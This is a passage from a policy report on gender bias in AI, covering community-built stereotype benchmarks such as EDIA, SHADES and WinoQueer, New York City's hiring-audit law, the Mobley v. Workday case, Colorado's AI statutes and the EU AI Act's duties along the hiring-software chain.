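The correction had less effect on job ads. When the researchers labelled a hair-product ad as housing, Black users accounted for 43% to 44% of its views, close to the target the researchers had estimated. When they labelled it as employment, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% it reached with no correction. This suggests that Meta applies the correction less strictly where no settlement requires it, but the comparison measured race, not gender, so it does not show how well the system corrects a gender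 skew in job ads.

### Since the rulings

The French deadline passed in early 2026. In her interview with Anadolu Agency, published on 16 October 2026, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time a big technology company in Europe had to answer under a country's equal-treatment law. She did not mention any fine, court order or change Meta had made to its algorithm in response.

She also suspects that ethnicity or religion may influence who sees a job ad. Meta did not comment on this, and Global Witness's results could show only differences by gender and age. Location could have a similar effect, she said, because people from the same social group often live in the same neighbourhoods.

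The complainants can check any future correction without Meta's help by buying the same ads again and comparing the audiences. But this would test only the ads they buy, and the duty of care that the Dutch institute described applies to the whole algorithm. Checking everything the institute asked for would also require Meta to disclose what its own monitoring finds.

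## Stereotype tests built by affected communities

Global Witness chose which Facebook ads to test, but people who face gender stereotypes have had less say over the standard tests of language models. Those tests are mostly in English and about American society. Stereotype testing still concentrates on a few languages, according to *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). A test can detect only the stereotypes its writers thought to include, so several projects have asked other people to write the items.

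### What a few English-speaking writers miss

Some stereotypes are local. A researcher in California would be unlikely to think of one pair of sentences from Argentinian schools, in which the court disregards María's testimony at the trial of the military government but takes the dictator Videla's testimony seriously.

English tests are hard to translate into languages with grammatical gender. In French, "women are nice" is "les femmes sont gentilles", but "men are nice" needs "gentils", so a tester cannot change only the noun. In Spanish, a translator may render "nurse" as the masculine "enfermero". Argentinian researchers used word embeddings to compare 16 English words and their Spanish translations with lists of feminine and masculine words. Eight of the English words were closer to the feminine list, but only five of the Spanish ones were. The English and Spanish embeddings came from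 different texts, so grammar may not explain the whole difference.

Tests can also leave out whole groups. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, almost none of which considered non-binary people. A developer can fill this gap without a community project. For Apple's test *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 paid English speakers wrote 640 short texts, some of which call a person "they" or use no pronoun. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote these texts, they often added "he" or "she" according to stereotype. In one text, Eli Thompson had cooked dinner "for the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". But Apple's researchers chose the categories, and the test is only in English.

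### EDIA: testing without programming

EDIA (a Spanish acronym for "stereotypes and discrimination in artificial intelligence") is a free tool from the Argentinian foundation Vía Libre that lets people examine a language model without programming or statistics. *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2023) describes its development through workshops with experts on discrimination. The paper mentions groups of 70 and 30 experts in one place and three workshops of 50 people in another, so the total was probably between 100 and 150. Most worked on gender discrimination. All were unpaid volunteers, and the team did not manage to include people with disabilities or people without a university education.

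The experts most wanted to know where a model's data came from, so EDIA shows how often a word occurs in the training text and in which sentences. This helps users notice ambiguous words such as "rico", which can mean rich or tasty and whose feminine form, "rica", is part of the name Costa Rica.

Users can also write a sentence with a blank. In an invented example, a user enters "* no saben manejar" ("* can't drive") and two ways to fill the blank, "las mujeres" (women) and "los hombres" (men). EDIA shows how strongly the model prefers each version. Both subjects take the same verb form, so the comparison is grammatically fair. The user can adjust the wording and save the sentences to test other models.

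EDIA's designers wanted users to describe a bias in context, so they did not publish a ranking of models. In one workshop, participants found that a Spanish model associated words for female sexuality with disease and words for male sexuality with health.

In 2024 the team used EDIA in a course for 370 secondary-school teachers, mostly from in or near Córdoba province. *HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers and 5,370 students wrote 45,416 sentences, such as "Women exercise to look better". Gender was the type of bias they identified most often. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to recognise 53% of the sentences as stereotypes, compared with 33% of those in the Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, an older test. GPT-4o mini missed 37% and 22% respectively.

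These models may lack local knowledge, but some of the sentences may not express common stereotypes. For example, "Wind power is accessible to the rich" could be a comment on prices. People from other communities did not check the sentences.

### SHADES: one set of stereotypes in 16 languages

For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, initially from a project to build an open multilingual model. The speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, translated them into English and then into the other languages, and marked where people would recognise each one. They collected 304 stereotypes, and those about gender were the most widely shared between regions. They also wrote contrasting sentences, such as "Girls like blue" for "Boys like blue", by hand because changing one word can require changing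 others to agree with it grammatically.

For models that continue a text, the bias score is:

bias score = (1/|*S*|) log P(*S*|*B*) − (1/|*C*|) log P(*C*|*B*)

*B* is the beginning that both sentences share, *S* is the rest of the stereotyped sentence and *C* is the rest of the contrasting sentence. |*S*| and |*C*| are the lengths of *S* and *C* in tokens. One item is "nail polish is for girls", which a tester could contrast with "nail polish is for boys". If a model gives "girls" a probability of 30% and "boys" 20%, and each word is one token, the score is ln 0.30 − ln 0.20 = 0.41. A positive score indicates a preference for the stereotype, and zero indicates no preference.

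The largest version of Qwen2, a Chinese model, averaged 0.43 on Chinese stereotypes about women. For single-token endings, this would mean the stereotyped word was about 1.5 times as probable as the alternative. The smallest version averaged 0.10 on Chinese stereotypes about men, while Meta's Llama 3 averaged −0.11 on the same stereotypes, a slight preference for the alternative. Mitchell and colleagues also questioned chat models about the stereotypes, but got no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi.

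The score is less reliable when the group comes first, as in "Boys like blue", because it then also depends on how often sentences begin with "boys". A familiar saying such as "Boys will be boys" may score highly because it appears many times in the training data.

Later users have had to discard part of the set. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) could use only sentences that named the group first and kept the rest of the wording the same for every group. Only 194 of the 304 English stereotypes and 158 of the Chinese ones qualified. "Working women can't be good mothers" did not, because the version about men would need "fathers" instead of "mothers". A rule that makes a test technically cleaner can therefore remove stereotypes that matter particularly to women.

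*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses 12,000 items drawn from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Each item has two blanks, so that grammatical gender doesn't reveal the expected answer. The posts preserve local wording, but they differ between languages, so the results cannot isolate the effect of language.

### WinoQueer: from a survey to sentence pairs

Felkner and colleagues asked LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. They recruited 295 English-speaking adults through university mailing lists, online groups and social media. Respondents could choose more than one gender identity, and about 44% described themselves as women, 25% as non-binary and 20% as transgender.

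The researchers picked out the most common stereotypes from the answers and turned them into 182 phrases. They combined these with 11 sentence patterns, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and terms for nine identity groups. They then paired each sentence with a matching one about straight people or cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). The test contains 45,540 pairs.

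One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the shared words, "people are sinful", after each group's name. If the other words are equally likely in both sentences, the pair counts towards the stereotype whether "sinful" is twice as likely in the first sentence or only 1% more likely. As with the sentence pairs used on OLMo 2, the score is the share of pairs that favour the stereotype, but it is given as a percentage, so 50 is neutral.

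| Stereotypes about | Average of 20 models | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Asexual people | 75.9 | 97.3 |
| Non-binary people | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| Lesbians | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Transgender people | 65.4 | 27.2 |

On average, the models favoured the stereotype in two out of three pairs. GPT-2 medium looks nearly neutral overall only because very different results for different groups cancel out. Its extreme scores may reflect particular words more than prejudice, since thousands of pairs reuse the same few terms.

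Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on tweets about them. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and 49.5 with the tweets. The researchers take this as support for using a community's own words, but they selected the tweets by hashtag, so not every author was necessarily LGBTQ+. Although the average with the tweets was close to 50, half of those models overcorrected and scored below 50, meaning that they applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. Further training also reduced bias less for non-binary and asexual people than for the LGBTQ+ community as a whole.

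### Whether developers changed anything

None of the three projects reports that a developer changed a commercial model or its training data because of the results. Felkner and colleagues altered only their own copies of the models. EDIA offers no way to reduce a bias, and the terms of SHADES allow its use for testing but not training. A developer that found a problem using either would have to devise its own remedy.

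Newer models do better on SHADES. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) turned several stereotype sets into multiple-choice questions and applied the BBQ bias score. On SHADES, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.34, GPT-5.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. The newer models also did better on BBQ, so the improvement looks general rather than specific to SHADES.

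The same models did much worse on LACES, a new set of 4,789 associations with nationalities, collected from 83 people in 15 countries. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.52. Ivetta and colleagues conclude that existing remedies work poorly on regional stereotypes. But food is the largest topic in LACES, and a model that links piscola with Chile may simply know where the drink comes from. LACES covers nationality rather than gender, so its results cannot show how these models treat women. Two of its authors work at Google, but the paper reports no change to Gemini.

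### Public red-teaming and other recent projects

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025), a UNESCO playbook based on its work with the organisation Humane Intelligence, explains how groups can do this themselves. Its examples include gender-based violence that generative AI makes possible. Participants choose the subject and can use what they find to campaign for changes. This gives them more control than a survey does, but their results do not show how often ordinary users would see harmful outputs.

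Projects vary in how much they involve the people concerned. *StereoTales* (2026) analyses stories that 23 models wrote in ten languages, but all 247 human raters were in the UK. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members help decide what makes a good picture of their culture, and a program then applies those criteria. Blind and low-vision participants took part in pairs with sighted people. The paper cautions that taking part may not lead to better pictures from the models people use.

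### Participation without influence

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned that involving communities can be exploitative, and called superficial involvement "participation-washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the charge that designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. In a later version of their paper, Sloane and colleagues (2022) distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Under the definitions in *ONION* (2025), people who are consulted give their views but have no power to decide, while participation as justice tries to correct imbalances of power.

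By that standard, EDIA, SHADES and WinoQueer let people influence a test but not a model. The public members of STANDING Together could vote on its health-data recommendations, although following them is also voluntary.

The projects rewarded people differently. Volunteers at EDIA's design workshops each gave three hours without pay. The teachers behind HESEIA were also unpaid, but they got a free, officially accredited course with meals. SHADES named all its contributors as authors. Apple paid ProText's writers, but they had no say in what it measured.

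Contributors do not necessarily represent a whole community. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American, with too few older, Black, Hispanic and Native American people, and SHADES has no stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa. Community members may also understate some stereotypes. On a five-point scale, LACES participants rated negative stereotypes about their own nationality as less well known (3.51) than positive ones (4.27), but rated the two almost equally for other nationalities.

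Even a willing organiser has to simplify what people contribute. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who turn participants' work into material for AI systems, and described how hard it is to fit messy, contextual information into those systems. Details can get lost, as in WinoQueer, where a respondent's account of harm becomes a short phrase that a program combines with a list of names.

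Defenders of participation reply that excluding people is worse. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* argues that AI is more likely to rest on flawed assumptions when people are left out, and that participation includes heeding those who refuse a system altogether. *Participatory AI* (2025) accepts that participation may not be enough where power is very unequal, and that communities sometimes need tools to resist AI systems.

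EDIA's designers want companies to employ discrimination experts permanently and involve them well before a product's release. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that governance frameworks rarely tie community input to changes in a system. It proposes a ledger that records what people contributed, what changed as a result and what they are owed. A contributor to SHADES could use it to check whether a developer had acted on a stereotype she reported. But the developer would first have to agree to keep the ledger, or be required to by law.

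## New York City's audit law and the liability of hiring-software vendors

Developers can ignore stereotype tests, and in most places employers can buy hiring software without testing it. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require a bias audit of such software. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, prohibits employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has compared the results by sex and race within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Since then, a lawsuit in California and a law in Colorado have raised the question of whether vendors should also be held responsible for bias in their software. Meanwhile, the federal government has turned against much of this kind of regulation.

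### What the law requires of employers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that treats a score as one of four equally weighted criteria is therefore not covered, even if the score determines the outcome in many close cases.

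The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job or whom the employer is considering for promotion. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply doesn't need an audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Facebook's delivery of job ads would be exempt for the same reason.

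Before using a covered tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

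The employer must make sure a hiring tool is audited, even if another company built it. The law prohibits employers from using an unaudited tool but doesn't prohibit vendors from selling one. This is practical because the city can enforce the law against anyone who hires there, wherever the vendor is based, and the employer has the records of who applied and who advanced. But the employer usually can't see the training data or change the model. A vendor may commission an audit for all its customers, but the law doesn't require it to, and a customer without an audit has to stop using the product.

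Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a poor audit result. The department's guide says that other laws still prohibit discrimination, but leaves employers to work out what those laws require.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The impact ratio for women is 47% divided by 48%, or 0.98. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In the city's second example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

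Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Many people compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The hypothetical employer at the start of this report selected 38% of women and 52% of men, a ratio of 0.73, so it fails the test even though its system's error rates were equal for women and men.

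The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In the city's first example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its size and selection rate.

The law requires separate ratios for combinations of sex and race, and some of these groups can be small. In the "culture fit" example, the ratio is 0.82 for all women but 0.33 for Asian women. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, so the lower ratio is more a reason to investigate than proof of bias.

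For tools that give scores, comparing how many women and men score above the median may miss a gap in who gets selected. Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 48 women and 52 men score above the median, a ratio of 0.92 (48% divided by 52%). If the employer interviews only the top 20, and five of them are women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.33 (5% divided by 15%). An employer whose audit follows only the minimum rules for scoring tools would publish the 0.92 but not the 0.33.

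### What pooled data can hide

An audit normally has to use records from real hiring, and it can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. In this invented example, the vendor has two customers:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
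| Employer A | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 0.96 |

Employer B can publish the pooled ratio of 0.96, although the tool selects women for Employer B's jobs half as often as men. Pooling can also produce a gap between men and women when neither employer has one. For example, the tool might select 50% of both men and women at one employer and 10% of both at another. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men apply to the second employer, the tool selects 18% of women and 42% of men overall.

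The employers in a pool do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. This is a serious weakness because opposite biases in different occupations can offset each other. In the PNAS study of résumé screening, women scored lower than men in male-dominated occupations and higher in female-dominated ones. A pooled audit of a tool with that pattern could produce a ratio close to 1. The city's rules are a minimum, so an auditor could add a ratio for each employer and occupation, but no one is required to request it.

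Missing data can also distort the result. The auditor leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and reports only how many there were. The city does not allow employers to guess the missing data, for example from names. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the problems they met while building software for these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some periods of hiring if they disclose this.

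### How many employers publish an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases from a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may also be because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer with a worse result has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

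The city's own inspectors also had trouble identifying possible violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city department had found one.

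Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections under this law. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but if an employer never sent a notice, the applicant probably doesn't know that it used one.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms and consultants therefore told employers to expect stricter enforcement in 2026. Stricter enforcement would put more audits online, but those audits could still use pooled data and the median score.

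### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). By suing the vendor those employers shared, Mobley avoided having to sue each of them separately.

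US employment law mainly applies to employers, and Workday was not going to employ the plaintiff. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers give it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Under this theory, a spreadsheet maker would probably not be liable when a recruiter sorts applicants by her own criteria, because the recruiter is still doing the rejecting. The judge turned down a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers remain in control of hiring.

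In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday then tried to have further claims dismissed. At a hearing in June 2026 it argued that California's civil-rights law did not apply, which the judge called "odd" for a company based in California (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Later that month she refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

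At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Mobley's claims concern race, age and disability. But Title VII prohibits sex discrimination in the same terms as race discrimination, so a woman could use the agent theory against a vendor whose product marked women down. She would still need evidence, which a single applicant rarely has. A New York audit might supply some of it, though it would not have helped Mobley with his age and disability claims, because those audits do not measure either.

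### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to define each company's legal duties by statute. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Legislators later postponed its start date from February 2026 to the end of June. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law in April 2026 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026), and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

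The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education.

| | 2024 law, never implemented | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use reasonable care against discrimination; give deployers what they need to assess the system's impact; report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general | Tell deployers the intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data; notify them of important updates |
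| Deployer | Use reasonable care against discrimination; run a risk-management programme; assess the system's impact; check every year for discrimination | Tell people that it uses the system; explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days; let people correct their data and ask for human review |

The new law dropped the duty to look for discrimination. An employer can comply without comparing the results for women and men, and a developer only has to disclose the limitations it knows about. A woman who receives an explanation will learn what part the software played in her rejection, but not how it treated other women.

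The law goes further on liability. If someone proves unlawful discrimination under the state's existing laws, the court divides the fault between the software's developer and the employer that deployed it. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault because its model penalised women, and the employer 30% at fault because it ignored complaints. Their shares would be $70,000 and $30,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Neither company can use a contract to shift damages for its own part in the discrimination to the other. Without that rule, a large vendor could put such a term in every contract, and a small employer would have little choice but to sign.

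Several of the systems in earlier sections would fall outside the law. It exempts advertising, including Facebook's delivery of job ads, and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. It also exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review, without producing a score or recommendation. Google's Gemma model summarised English care records in this way, and its summaries played down women's needs.

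Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties in the table. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement is not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI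 suit, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and they give employers a reason to test their hiring software. Businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tools work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on the exception would be wise to have evidence that its tool meets these conditions. But the rules apply only where software replaces human involvement in the decision, so they will not cover many screening tools.

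### Federal policy since 2025

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful without proof of intent, much like indirect discrimination in Europe. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. The doctrine suits hiring software because a model that picks up a proxy for gender from old résumés has no intent to prove. A low impact ratio is often the first evidence in such a claim.

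President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025) told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as possible. It argues that when unequal results alone create a presumption of discrimination, employers protect themselves by balancing their workforce by group instead of judging people on merit. The Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley's case against Workday in 2024, decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate-impact complaints.

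Title VII does not require equal selection rates, since an employer can justify a gap. The worry about balancing still has some basis, because equalising rates can mean turning down suitable applicants. Critics, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, reply that without disparate-impact claims, employers can keep practices that exclude people for no good reason unless someone can prove a discriminatory motive. The order cannot repeal what Congress enacted, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but now without the help of the commission's investigators.

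A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It criticizes developers who build ideas about diversity into a model's answers, and its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order covers federal purchases, not the hiring software that private employers buy, but the large developers sell to both the government and private employers.

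The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the order would push companies to stop working to reduce bias and would leave models less accurate. Both sides appeal to accuracy, but a request such as "a photo of an engineer" has no single correct answer. A developer has to choose whether to aim for the share of women in the training pictures, their share of the profession or an even split, or to leave the model as it is.

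The administration has made the same argument against the states. In a December 2025 order, it claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A further federal proposal in July 2026 singled out the Colorado law two months after the state had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The administration's claim was open to dispute because the 2024 law called for reasonable care and did not prescribe equal results. However, no developer ever had to comply with the law, and no court ruled on what it required.

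## Rules that assign duties along the chain: the EU, the Council of Europe and China

Unlike Colorado, the European Union has kept a law that requires companies to look for discrimination in AI systems, but it has postponed most of the duties that matter for hiring. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns separate duties to the builders and users of AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or targets job advertisements (Annex III). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties for hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

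### One hiring system under the AI Act

Suppose a vendor sells a product that scores job applications. The vendor built it by fine-tuning another company's general-purpose language model on past applications from its customers and from a free dataset that a university published. A private logistics firm and a city council buy the product.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions that determine who has which duties. A company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name is its provider, even if someone else developed it for the company or it is free. People who use a system only for personal purposes are not deployers.

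| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties relevant to gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| University | None | None |
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Publish a summary of the training content; give the vendor technical information |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Examine the data for bias and correct it; limit feedback loops; monitor the product after sale |
| Logistics firm | Deployer | Check the input data it controls; monitor the product; suspend use if it presents a risk |
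| City council | Deployer and public body | The same as the logistics firm, plus an impact assessment |

Article 10 requires the vendor to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The vendor must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Its data practices must also cover labelling, cleaning and the assumptions about what the data measure. For example, if the labels record who was hired, the vendor is assuming that recruiters chose the most suitable people.

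Article 10 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom customers will use the product. It sets no minimum share of women and no maximum gap in results between women and men, and it does not specify whether selection rates or error rates should be equal. A technical standard could make the duty more specific, but the *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the European standard on managing bias as still in development.

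Article 15 requires vendors of products that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and women make up 45% of the first shortlists. The odds that a shortlisted candidate is a woman are then 45 to 55, or 0.82. If the product learned from those shortlists and each round multiplied the odds by 0.82 again, women's share would fall to 40% and then 35%. Feedback did not always amplify bias in Proskurina and Kattamuri's experiments, so the vendor would have to measure its effect. A vendor that retrains only between releases may fall outside this rule, but Article 10 also requires it to look for bias where outputs influence future inputs.

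Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor the product after sale by collecting and reviewing experience from real use, so that it can correct faults. To compare women's results with men's, the vendor needs its customers, the employers, to record gender and share either the data or the totals. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

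**The two employers.** Article 26 requires each employer to follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. An employer is also responsible for any input data it controls. For example, the product might let the logistics firm upload the applications of its best current drivers as a pattern for new ones. If almost all of those drivers are men, the firm has to consider whether the sample is representative enough.

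An employer that has reason to think the product threatens fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The employer must also report any "serious incident" immediately. The Act's definition of that term includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so an employer that discovered unlawful sex discrimination might have to report it.

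Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to monitor a hiring system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but it doesn't require them to compare selection rates by gender. If the vendor's instructions leave out this comparison, an employer could follow them carefully and miss a large gap. Employers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant who learns of a problem later.

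**The impact assessment.** Only the council has to assess the product's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires this assessment of public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists healthcare, education, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private hospital would therefore probably have to assess its hiring software, but the logistics firm would not, even if it hired many more people.

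The council must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what it will do if harm occurs. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases it may rely on the vendor's existing assessment, and the 2026 amendments let it reuse relevant parts of its data-protection assessment. However, neither document necessarily contains a comparison of women and men among the council's own applicants.

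Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. They must use the European Commission's template, according to its *General FAQ*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary's stated aim is to help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data-protection law.

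Article 53 does not require the company to count women and men or to report what its filters removed. The vendor might learn that the model was trained on Common Crawl, but it would need research like Stranisci and Hardmeier's to learn how few of the people named there are women. The company must also keep a technical file for the Commission's AI Office that covers, "where applicable", methods for detecting identifiable biases, but it can leave those methods out of the separate information it gives to vendors.

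The vendor can try to get more by contract. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers of models and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 amendments let authorities impose fines for breaches of this requirement.

### What equality bodies can see

National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can access documents that companies keep under the Act. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counted 208 such bodies on the published list.

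Under the original Article 77, an equality body could ask the vendor or the employer directly for documentation about a high-risk system in Annex III. Since July 2026 it has had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain the documents from the company "without undue delay". Under the amended article, access is no longer limited to documentation about Annex III systems. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

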